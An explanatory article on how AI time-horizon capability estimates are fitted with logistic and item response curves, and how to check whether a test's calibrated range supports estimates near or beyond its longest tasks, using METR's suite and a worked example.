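# Reporting and acting on AI capability estimates that lie beyond a test's calibrated range

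## How a capability estimate is read off a fitted curve

A capability evaluation gives an AI system a set of tasks and records which ones it solves. The simplest result is the share solved, but that depends on the tasks as well as the system, so a model that solves 86% of one test might solve 40% of a harder one. To get a figure that is useful beyond one set of tasks, evaluators instead estimate the system's ability as a position on a scale of task difficulty. They fit a curve that gives the probability of success at each difficulty, then find the difficulty at which that probability falls to a chosen level, usually one half.

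The method works well while the model still fails a fair number of the harder tasks. Once a model solves nearly every task, the difficulty at which its success rate would fall to one half lies in a range where the test has few or no tasks. The fitted curve still gives a value there, but that value is an extrapolation that depends on the assumed shape of the curve. People use such estimates to compare models, forecast progress and judge whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, so it matters how much of an estimate comes from the test results and how much from the formula.

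### Difficulty, ability and the success curve

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates what AI models can do autonomously, places tasks on a difficulty scale by the time a skilled person needs to complete them. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times (an average on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the effect of one very slow attempt). For tasks without a reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or a time from its own quality checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Human time is a useful measure because it tracks what models can do. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the approach, the time human experts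 took strongly predicted whether a model would succeed on a given task.

METR's tasks run from about one second to more than 20 hours, so it is convenient to work with the logarithm of the time. Let x be the base-2 logarithm of a task's length in hours. A 1-hour task has x = 0, a 4-hour task x = 2 and a 15-minute task x = −2, and each step of 1 is a doubling. The success curve, meaning the fitted probability that a given model solves a task as a function of the task's difficulty, usually takes the logistic form:

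p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(h − x)))

Here p is the probability of success, h is the model's ability on the same scale as x, and b is a positive slope. When x equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. As tasks get shorter, p approaches 1, and as they get longer, it approaches 0. The larger b is, the fewer doublings of task length this change takes.

The assumption inside this formula is easier to see after rearranging it:

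ln(p / (1 − p)) = b(h − x)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and the right side is a straight line in x. Every doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor, exp(−b), whether from one minute to two or from 20 hours to 40. This pattern can be checked against results only within the range of task lengths tested, so an estimate extrapolated past the longest task relies entirely on the assumption that the pattern continues.

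Converting h back into hours gives the 50% time horizon, the human completion time of tasks that the model is predicted to solve half the time. The same curve gives time horizons for other success rates. The predicted success rate is p at x = h − ln(p / (1 − p)) / b, so the 80% time horizon, which METR publishes alongside the 50% one, is 1.39/b doublings shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an AI agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the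 rest. Much of the uncertainty about success therefore comes from which task is drawn.

An analyst fits the curve by finding the values of b and h that make the observed successes and failures most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes METR's method. Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and METR fits b and h separately for each model. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that a large family does not dominate the fit.

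### The same curve in item response theory

The mathematics is older than AI testing. Item response theory (IRT) is the branch of statistics that places test-takers' abilities and test items' difficulties on one scale, and its simplest member is the one-parameter or Rasch model:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − d)))

θ is the ability of the test-taker and d the difficulty of the item. Set θ = bh and d = bx, and this is the success curve above. The match is exact if all models share one slope b. METR's standard fit departs from it by giving every model its own slope.

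In the success curve, the difficulty x is known beforehand because somebody timed people on the task. In the Rasch model, the analyst estimates every difficulty d together with every ability, using the whole table of results for many test-takers and many items. An item that only the strongest test-takers solve gets a high difficulty, and a test-taker who solves hard items gets a high ability. The resulting scale has no natural zero, since adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. An outsider therefore can't interpret an IRT ability of 1.7, whereas anyone who has done two hours' work has some idea of what a two-hour horizon means.

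Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, combine the two approaches by treating a time horizon as an IRT ability converted into human time. In outline, their method estimates the tasks' difficulties and the models' abilities from the results, then fits a curve relating difficulty to human time. A model's time horizon is the human time whose predicted difficulty gives that model an even chance of success. METR's formula does all this in one step by assuming that difficulty increases linearly with the logarithm of human time.

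Nguyen and Fithian checked that assumption on METR's data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI models, by allowing the fitted line to bend. The assumption held fairly well over most of the range. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, though, difficulty for AI models hardly rose with human time, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten. The models' estimated abilities barely changed. Rescaled to minutes, they matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). So the ranking and rough spacing of the models seem reliable, but the conversion from ability to human time is less so, at least between about 2 and 30 minutes.

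Estimates beyond the longest tasks depend on two unknowns, the shape of the success curve and how difficulty changes with human time. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect newly built, longer tasks to follow the same straight line between human time and difficulty. The line could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or become steep.

### The calibrated range, and an example

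The calibrated range of a test is the span of difficulty where it has enough tasks of well-measured difficulty to estimate a model's ability. Twenty tasks whose human completion times are guesses may give no better an estimate than five whose times are known. The calibrated range can also end below the test's longest task, if too few tasks are near that length or their times are poorly measured.

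The example test is a constructed data set of 125 tasks of four different lengths. The model tries each task once.

| Task length | x (log2 hours) | Tasks | Solved | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | −2 | 60 | 57 | 95% | 94.1% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 40 | 34 | 85% | 86.5% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 20 | 14 | 70% | 72.0% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 50.7% |

Maximum likelihood gives a slope b of 0.457 and an intercept of 1.857. The intercept is the log odds of success on a 1-hour task (x = 0), and it equals b times h. So h = 1.857 / 0.457 = 4.06, and the estimated 50% time horizon is 2^4.06 = 16.7, or about 17 hours, which is slightly longer than the longest tasks in the test.

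The curve fits the data well. At the three shorter lengths, the fitted rates are within two or three percentage points of the observed ones, and at 16 hours the curve predicts 2.5 successes where the model had 3. An evaluator could publish "17 hours" on the basis of this table, but the model did not fail more often than it succeeded at any of the four lengths, so the 50% point comes from extending the curve beyond the longest length tested.

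The same two parameters also give time horizons at other success rates. The 80% time horizon is 2.0 hours. This is an interpolation, since it falls between the forty 1-hour tasks and the twenty 4-hour tasks and has plenty of results on either side. The 20% time horizon is 137 hours, more than eight times the length of the longest task the model attempted. It is calculated in the same way but has much weaker support, because it is an extrapolation with results on only one side.

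Interpolation is safer than extrapolation even if the logistic formula is wrong, provided that longer tasks are, on average, no easier than shorter ones. The fitted curve puts the model's success rate on 8-hour tasks at 62%. The test contains no such tasks, but the true rate must lie between the true rates at 4 and 16 hours, which limits the error a wrong formula can cause. For 64-hour tasks the curve gives 29%, but the assumption about task length implies only that the true rate is no higher than at 16 hours, and it could be zero. If a model truly solves more than half of the longest tasks in the test, its 50% horizon lies beyond them, and without an assumed curve the results set no upper limit on that horizon.

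An estimate of 17 hours is only slightly beyond the test's longest tasks, which take 16 hours, but the test has only five tasks of that length. A model with a true success rate of 30% on those tasks would solve three or more of them about one time in six, and a model with a true rate of 80% would solve three or fewer about one time in four. Solving three of the five is therefore an unremarkable result for models whose horizons are well short of 16 hours and for models whose horizons are far beyond it. The results that constrain the curve come from tasks of 4 hours or less, so the test's calibrated range ends at about 4 hours. How many tasks are enough depends on how precise an answer one needs, but five is too few for most purposes.

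Repeating the five tasks would add limited information, because in METR's data a model's attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that the attempts were all successes or all failures in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Eight attempts at each of five tasks therefore provide considerably less information than forty separate observations, and a part of the scale with few tasks needs more tasks rather than more attempts.

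### METR's suite and three estimates near its edge

The real counterpart of the example test is Time Horizon 1.1, the task suite that METR adopted early in 2026. It has 228 tasks in 79 families. Of these, 66 are very short tasks written for the purpose (the SWAA set), 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and 5 are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR extended the suite in November 2026 with tasks estimated to take people far longer.

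Version 1.1 has few long tasks. According to METR, 31 of its 228 tasks take people 8 hours or more, up from 14 of 170 in the original suite. Only five take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. The lengths of these tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. Among tasks that METR estimated first and timed later, about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task labelled "16 hours" could easily take 6 hours or 40.

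Across three Anthropic models, the estimates move into this region. The 95% intervals come from redrawing the set of tasks at random many times, refitting the curve each time and keeping the middle 95% of the results.

| Model | Task suite | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | original (170 tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
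| Claude Opus 4.6 | Time Horizon 1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Time Horizon 1.1 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

The often-quoted figure for Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, belongs to the older suite. One of the main authors of the original time-horizon work, writing for METR, took the width of its interval at face value and had "no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The second row shows what more long tasks can do. The estimate itself moved by only 11%, but the upper limit of the interval, which had stood at 4.4 times the estimate, came down to 2.3 times. (Both rows predate a correction of March 2026 to METR's fitting procedure, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figures for the other two models come after it.)

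Then the models outgrew the new tasks as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), an essay by a METR researcher, gives an estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an upper limit that is again more than five times the estimate. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because there were few very long tasks and many of their human times were guesses. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an estimate of 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. METR regards measurements above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

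The calibrated range of Time Horizon 1.1 ends at 16 hours at the latest. It probably ends nearer 8 hours if the tasks must have "well-measured difficulty", because most task lengths beyond that point are estimates. With the 8-hour cutoff, the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is already outside the range, even though the suite contains tasks of that length. The upper limits of the last two intervals, 66 and 55 hours, are outside the range with either cutoff. No task in the suite takes as long as 30 hours, so both limits come from extending the logistic curve past the last result. The stronger model also has the lower of the two upper limits, which would be odd if those limits measured how capable the models might be.

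## Checking whether the test supports the estimate

To check whether a test supports an ability estimate, an evaluator has to look at how much each task contributes to the estimate, how many tasks are close to it in difficulty, whether the model fails most harder tasks, and how much the estimate moves when a few results change. These checks need only the table of results, and evaluators should do them before anyone quotes the estimate.

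### How much each task contributes

An evaluator learns little from a task whose outcome was almost certain beforehand, such as one of a length at which the model succeeds 99% of the time. A task that the model solves half the time is much more informative. IRT quantifies this with test information, which describes how precisely a test measures at a given ability.

Let y be 1 if the model solves a task and 0 if it fails. The task adds y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) to the log-likelihood, the quantity that the fit maximizes. Because p changes with h at the rate bp(1 − p), the derivative of that term with respect to h is b(y − p). Differentiating again gives −b²p(1 − p), which no longer contains y. Test information is the sum of these second derivatives over all tasks, with the sign reversed:

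I(h) = b² Σ p(1 − p)

The larger this is, the more sharply the likelihood falls away on either side of its peak, and the fewer values of h fit the results. If the slope and the task difficulties are known, the standard error is approximately

SE(h) = 1 / √I(h)

The result is in doublings of task length, because h is a base-2 logarithm. The term p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a task with an even chance of success, 0.09 at a 90% chance and about 0.01 at 99%, so it takes about 25 tasks at 99% to match one with an even chance. An evaluator can calculate this before testing a model, given the task lengths and a plausible slope.

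Here is the calculation for the example test, at its fitted slope of 0.457:

| Model's 50% time horizon | Standard error, slope known | Standard error, slope also estimated | Share of information from tasks within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.44 doublings | 0.55 | 58% |
| 17 hours | 0.60 | 1.3 | 9% |
| 128 hours | 0.98 | 3.2 | 0% |

The errors in the second column look too small. For a model whose horizon is eight times the length of the longest task, the error is only 0.98 doublings, or about a factor of two. That figure depends on the assumption that the logistic curve, with a slope of exactly 0.457, holds all the way to 128 hours. Under that assumption, success rates of 98% on 15-minute tasks and 96% on 1-hour tasks are evidence about 128-hour tasks.

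In practice the evaluator estimates the slope from the same results, and the third column accounts for the added uncertainty. An error in the slope matters more the further the estimate lies from most of the informative tasks. Having to estimate the slope makes little difference at 2 hours but more than doubles the standard error at 17 hours. At 128 hours, the standard error reaches 3.2 doublings, a factor of nine. These figures still assume that the curve is logistic, so the last column is also worth checking. It shows that at 17 hours, 91% of the information comes from tasks of 4 hours or less.

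### Counting the tasks near the estimate

A quicker check is to count the tasks within a factor of two of the estimate. The model's chance of success on each is close to one half, so n of these tasks add about b²n/4 to the information and alone would give a standard error of about 2/(b√n) doublings. With the example's slope, about 19 tasks give a standard error of one doubling, and about 77 give half a doubling. The example test has five tasks in that range, from 8 to 33 hours, which alone would give a standard error of about two doublings.

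Measuring time horizons at very high success rates takes far more tasks. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that a 99% time horizon requires about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If broken tasks limited every model's score to 98%, METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

The count should include only tasks of well-measured difficulty. For Claude Mythos Preview, the span from 8 to 32 hours contains all 31 of the long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, but METR only estimated the lengths of 26 of them, and the remaining 5 seem too few. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the task times across the whole suite are expert estimates, not measurements. Among tasks of 8 hours or more, the share is 84%.

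Errors in task length carry over to the estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower models' horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

METR tried a cruder test in its review of modelling assumptions. It relabelled every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task and refitted the curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons remained above 8 hours, and METR concluded that the long horizons weren't caused by gross overestimates of task length. That seems right, but the relabelled data has no tasks longer than 8 hours, so the refit can't confirm a horizon above 8 hours either.

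### Looking for a band that the model mostly fails

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes METR's method as bracketing a model's ability, which requires the suite to include both easy tasks that the model can solve and harder ones that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to set an upper bound on its time horizon.

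An evaluator can check for this by grouping the tasks into bands by length and seeing whether the success rate in any band is clearly below one half. The example test has no such band, so its results don't set an upper bound on the estimate.

When a band has few tasks, it is hard to show that a model's true success rate is clearly below one half. A model with a true rate of exactly one half would solve at most one of five tasks 19% of the time, so one success in five is only weak evidence of a lower rate. At the usual 5% level, the model would have to fail all five tasks. It could solve at most one task in a band of 10, or five in a band of 20. The five 16-hour tasks in the example test could therefore bracket the estimate only if the model failed all of them.

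Evaluators can run out of hard tasks at any task length. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes a test of how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves tasks without writing out its reasoning. The model solved nearly the whole suite, and its time horizon was estimated at roughly 8 minutes to 1 hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, based on mathematics alone, gives that range some outside support.

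### Removing tasks and changing outcomes

The remaining checks involve refitting the curve to slightly different data. On the example test, suppose the model had solved a different number of the five 16-hour tasks, with every other result unchanged:

| 16-hour tasks solved | Slope b | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.61 | 7.6 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 2 of 5 | 0.53 | 11 hours | 1.8 hours |
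| 3 of 5 | 0.46 | 17 hours | 2.0 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 0.38 | 32 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 5 of 5 | 0.30 | 90 hours | 3.7 hours |

Changing the results of five tasks out of 125 can change the 50% horizon by a factor of 12. Each extra success flattens the curve, and a flatter curve takes many more doublings of task length to fall to 50%, so the horizon increases by larger steps towards the bottom of the table. Any of these rows could be due to luck. A model with a true success rate of 50% on 16-hour tasks would solve two, three or four of them 78% of the time, and those three results give horizons from 11 to 32 hours. The 80% horizon changes much less, because most of the tasks near it have the same results in every row.

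Removing a single long task has a similar effect. Removing one of the solved 16-hour tasks lowers the estimate from 17 to 13 hours, and removing one of the failed ones raises it to 23. Removing one of the 57 solved 15-minute tasks changes it by about 1%. Failures on very short tasks can matter more because they flatten the slope, and how much they matter depends on the choice of curve. For the real suite, METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours, the estimate before METR corrected its fitting procedure, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

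Another useful check is to refit without the whole hardest band. Without its five 16-hour tasks, the example test gives a horizon of 11.5 hours, about a third lower. The longest remaining tasks take 4 hours, so the new estimate is a longer extrapolation than the old one. Rough agreement between the two extrapolations doesn't confirm either, because they share most of their data and the same formula. The refit is reassuring only if the remaining tasks include some shorter and some longer than the new estimate.

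An evaluator can also refit with a whole category of tasks removed. About 15% of METR's suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. A developer could train on those tasks, so METR recalculated the horizons from the private tasks alone. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, in either direction. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR traced the fall almost entirely to RE-Bench, by comparing Opus 4.6 with its predecessor on the public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always solve:

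| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: reinforcement learning for a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: programming contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: repairing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| HCAST: "which does worse" | 0% | 0% |

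METR considers the scores legitimate. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench tasks. Those tasks involve optimizing something, which Opus 4.6 does especially well in general. METR suspects that the fall just shows how much a few tasks can matter.

METR's weighting by family size probably adds to the effect, because the RE-Bench tasks appear to be the only members of their families. Each would then count about 4.5 times as much as a task from a family of 20.

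The 7-hour figure isn't necessarily better than the 12-hour one, because leaving out legitimate results on hard tasks discards evidence where the suite has the least. But someone who had decided in advance to use only private tasks, which METR calls a reasonable choice, would have published 7 hours instead of 12.

### Why more tasks or more runs may not help

Even a suite of 228 tasks can give an imprecise estimate of a long horizon, and adding more short tasks, though easy, may help little. Take a model with a horizon of 128 hours on the example test, where the standard error is 0.98 doublings if the slope is known. Halving that error would take about 60 more tasks of 128 hours or about 940 more tasks of 15 minutes. If the evaluator also has to estimate the slope, the standard error starts at 3.2 doublings. The 60 long tasks would cut it to about 0.56, but the 940 short ones would cut it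 only to 2.6, because they measure the success rate at 15 minutes precisely but give little information about how fast that rate falls as tasks get longer.

The same thing happens in ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, analysed the results of 12 language models on 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. The success curve in that work has two extra parameters, one for lucky guesses and one for a ceiling on the success rate. Without them, an item's information is b²p(1 − p), as above. Mandujano Reyes then counted the items with information below 0.0001 at five points across the models' range of ability:

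| Position in the range of ability | Items with almost no information |
|---|---|
| Weakest model | 70.2% |
| 25th percentile | 20.9% |
| Median | 44.4% |
| 75th percentile | 63.4% |
| Strongest model | 88.0% |

Ten thousand items at that cutoff would together give a standard error of one unit, on a scale where the models range from about −7.4 to 6.8. So nearly nine-tenths of the items were close to useless for placing the strongest model.

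These percentages treat each item's estimated difficulty as exact, which is optimistic when the estimates come from only 12 models. When Mandujano Reyes averaged over the uncertainty in difficulty, the share fell to 6.5% for the strongest model, 9.3% for the weakest, and almost nothing for those in between. It fell because the average allows for the possibility that an item that looks far too easy is harder than estimated. The 88% is therefore probably too high. Still, 0.0001 is a very low threshold, and an item above it may contribute very little. The same analysis could rank only 2 of the 66 pairs of models with 95% confidence. The approximation it uses may partly explain this, since plain accuracy on so many items would usually separate more pairs.

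Repeat runs have a different limitation. If every run counted as a new task, eight runs of each task would divide the standard error by 2.8, but because runs of the same task tend to end alike, the gain is much smaller. METR's split for GPT-5 (a third of tasks always solved, a third never, a third mixed) gives a rough idea of its size. If the model solves the mixed tasks about half the time, the correlation r between two runs of the same task is about two-thirds. For estimating the average success rate at that length, k runs of one task are then worth

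k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

single runs of different tasks. Eight runs are worth 1.4, and no number of runs is worth more than 1.5. Running the five 16-hour tasks eight times each would be about as informative as having seven such tasks. Repeat runs do show how reliably the model solves those particular five, but that is a different question.

### A checklist

The cutoffs below are judgements, and an evaluator whose decision depends on a small difference should tighten them. The last column applies them to the example test and its estimate of 17 hours.

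| Check | Fails if | Example test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error at the estimate, with the slope estimated | It exceeds one doubling | 1.3 doublings: fails |
| Tasks within a factor of two of the estimate | Fewer than about 20 have measured human times | 5 tasks: fails |
| Bracketing | No band of harder tasks has a success rate clearly below one half | 3 of 5 solved in the hardest band: fails |
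| Refit without the hardest band | The estimate moves by more than a factor of 1.5, or exceeds the longest remaining task | 11.5 hours, with no task over 4 hours: fails |
| One outcome changed near the estimate | The estimate moves by more than a factor of 1.5 | Up to 32 hours: fails |
| Refit without a category of tasks | The estimate moves by more than a factor of 1.5 | Not applicable |

Opus 4.6 fails the last check because 12 hours is 1.67 times 7 hours 11 minutes. Evaluators can publish such results alongside the estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, has an appendix for time-horizon diagnostics.

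If an estimate is bracketed but has too few tasks near it, it is imprecise, and a wide interval can express that. If it isn't bracketed, any upper limit comes from the assumed curve. The same results can support one estimate but not another. In the example test, they can't support the 17-hour estimate, but an evaluator could still quote the 80% horizon of 2.0 hours, which is an interpolation and stays between 1.8 and 2.6 hours when one 16-hour outcome is changed.

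## Choosing the curve and testing how much depends on it

When an estimate lies past the hardest tasks, the evaluator's choice of formula supplies part of the answer. The simplest way to find out how large a part is to fit several formulas to the same results. Here are four fits to the example test, each with two parameters and each by maximum likelihood:

| | 15 min | 1 h | 4 h | 16 h | 64 h | 256 h | 50% horizon | 20% horizon |
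|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 95% | 85% | 70% | 60% | no tasks | no tasks | | |
| Normal curve | 94% | 86% | 72% | 52% | 33% | 17% | 19 h | 183 h |
| Logistic | 94% | 86% | 72% | 51% | 29% | 14% | 17 h | 137 h |
| Weibull | 94% | 87% | 73% | 50% | 21% | 3% | 16 h | 68 h |
| Cauchy | 91% | 87% | 77% | 46% | 20% | 12% | 14 h | 66 h |

The first three curves stay within three percentage points of each other at every length in the test. The results can't distinguish between them, because the observed outcomes are only 1.2 times as probable under the best of the three as under the worst. The Cauchy curve fits less well by a factor of 2.7, which is weak evidence against it. At 256 hours, the predictions range from 3% to 17%.

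The curves diverge because each formula treats a doubling of task length differently. In the logistic curve, a doubling multiplies the odds of success by 0.63. In the Weibull curve, it multiplies the negative logarithm of the success probability by 1.5. The two curves are almost the same between 15 minutes and 16 hours, but the Weibull curve falls much faster beyond that. The 20% horizon varies by a factor of 2.8 across the four curves, while the 50% horizon varies only from 14 to 19 hours because it lies at the edge of the tested lengths, where all four curves have to pass close to the same results.

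*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of AI models on Project Euler's mathematical puzzles, found the same agreement inside the data. A logistic curve in the logarithm of human time and an exponential decay in human time itself ranked the models very similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The study uses the logistic for convenience and draws no conclusion from it about how a model's reasoning degrades on harder problems.

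A theory of why models fail on longer tasks might justify one curve over the others, but the fit can't provide that theory. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines attempts to infer one from METR's curves. Ord proposed in 2025 that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human time, and concluded in 2026 that this chance declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that logistic curves as shallow as these don't establish a decline. If each task had its own constant failure rate, the agent's successes on long tasks would come mostly from tasks with low rates, so the average curve would flatten as though the risk were falling. Whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same logistic curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within a task. The ratio in the example test is about an eighth. Repeated runs of each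 task can help tell these cases apart, but on METR's current suite Zhao's result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

### How a better performance lowers the score

If the model in the example test had solved all sixty of the 15-minute tasks instead of 57, with every other result unchanged, its estimated 50% horizon would have fallen from 17 hours to 10.6 hours.

The logistic curve approaches 100% quickly as tasks get shorter, so a steep curve makes failures on very easy tasks extremely improbable. A failure where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a failure at even odds. The fit therefore accommodates the three failures with a shallow slope of 0.457. Without them, the slope rises to 0.664. The two curves cross just below 4 hours, where both give a success rate of about 72%. For shorter tasks, the curve fitted without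 the failures is higher, so the 80% horizon rises from 2.0 to 2.5 hours. For longer tasks it is lower, and the predicted success rate on 16-hour tasks drops from 51% to 40%, although the model's results on those tasks are unchanged.

An evaluator can work out which tasks have this perverse effect. Let m and v be the mean and variance of the task lengths x, with each task weighted by p(1 − p). One more success on a task of length x changes the fitted log odds at h by an amount proportional to

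1 + (x − m)(h − m) / v

For an estimate above m, this is negative for every task with x below m − v / (h − m). In the example, m is 0.48 (1.4 hours), v is 3.5 and h is 4.06, so the cutoff is −0.49, or 43 minutes. An extra success on any shorter task lowers the 50% horizon. If the estimate is close to m, the cutoff is so low that the test may have no tasks below it. As the estimate rises further above m, the cutoff rises towards m, and an extra success lowers the estimate on more of the tasks.

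This happened in METR's data too. In a March 2026 review for METR of the modelling assumptions behind its time horizons, Alexander Barry changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6's horizon was the closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

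Hard tasks can also distort an estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a published 50% horizon of 59 minutes in March 2025, even though it solved almost 60% of the 1- to 2-hour tasks. *How to game the METR plot* traces the discrepancy to the 2- to 4-hour tasks, where the model solved nothing. To match those failures, the logistic curve fell so steeply that it passed below the 95% intervals for two shorter bands. METR acknowledged in a January 2026 note that a two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom separately. Improving on tasks that a model mostly fails can therefore lower its 80% horizon. The note suggested a flexible curve that can only go down, but METR had not adopted it, partly because it wanted a method that people could easily understand.

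### A lapse parameter

Experimental psychologists met the problem of easy failures long before AI evaluators did. A person who watches for faint flashes of light will sometimes miss a bright one because they blinked or pressed the wrong key. Such a failure, a lapse, has nothing to do with how hard the flash was to see. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The Psychometric Function*, used simulations to show that ignoring lapses can seriously bias the fitted curve. Their remedy adds a lapse rate λ to the formula and lets it vary within a narrow range, such as 0 to 6%. For tasks that nobody solves by guessing, the curve becomes

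p = (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−b(h − x)))

The success rate on very easy tasks now levels off at 1 − λ instead of 100%, so a few failures there no longer force a flatter slope. If s is the success rate the curve would have without lapses, each result's influence on the fit is multiplied by (1 − s) / (1 − p). With λ at 5% in the example test, this factor is about 0.36 for the 15-minute tasks and 0.95 for the 16-hour ones.

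| Lapse rate λ | Task length with 50% success | Task length with 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 h | 2.0 h |
| 2% | 15.6 h | 2.2 h |
| 5% | 14.7 h | 2.3 h |

A lapse rate of 5% accounts for all three failures on the 15-minute tasks, but the estimate falls only to about 15 hours, rather than to the 10.6 hours that came from turning those failures into successes. If the model lapses at a constant rate, a few of its failures on longer tasks are also lapses, and its underlying ability on those tasks is better than the raw success rate. The evaluator also has to decide whether "50%" refers to the underlying curve s or to the success rate including lapses. With λ at 5%, s reaches 50% at 16.7 hours, so h hardly changes, while the success rate including lapses reaches 50% at 14.7 hours. The second definition matches the usual meaning of a 50% time horizon.

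The example test can't determine λ. The maximum likelihood estimate is zero, but the results are only 1.5 times as probable if λ is zero as if it is 5%. Estimating λ precisely requires many tasks so easy that difficulty can't explain the failures, and someone has to read the transcripts to rule out broken tasks. Without such tasks and checks, the evaluator should fix λ at several plausible values and show the capability estimate for each.

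### METR's comparison of curves

Barry's review followed METR's discovery of an error in its own fits. Instead of the log-likelihood alone, METR's code had been maximizing

C × log-likelihood − (sum of squared slopes)

with C set to 10. Analysts add a penalty like this, a technique known as regularization, to stop a fit from chasing noise. Here it pulled every slope towards zero, and a shallower curve raises the 50% horizon of a strong model for the reason given above. It also lowers 80% horizons generally, and it tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models. The correction of 3 March 2026 set C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The earlier models, whose 50% points lay well inside the suite, changed less. Such an error is easy to make, because some common software, including scikit-learn's logistic regression, applies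 a penalty unless the user turns it off.

Barry then fitted a range of alternatives to the corrected data:

| Alternative | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Shared slope | All models have the same slope |
| Reliability ceiling | Multiplies the success rate by 0.995, which amounts to a fixed lapse rate of 0.5% |
| Beta-binomial with ceiling | Also lets a model's attempts at one task resemble each other |
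| Cauchy | Replaces the logistic with a curve that approaches 0% and 100% very slowly |
| Weibull | Treats failure as a "death" that may occur at any point in a task |
| Least squares, logistic or Cauchy | Minimizes squared errors in the success rates, so that a surprising failure counts for less |
| Non-parametric fits | Follow the observed rates without a fixed formula (local regression, a monotone spline, isotonic regression and a rolling average) |

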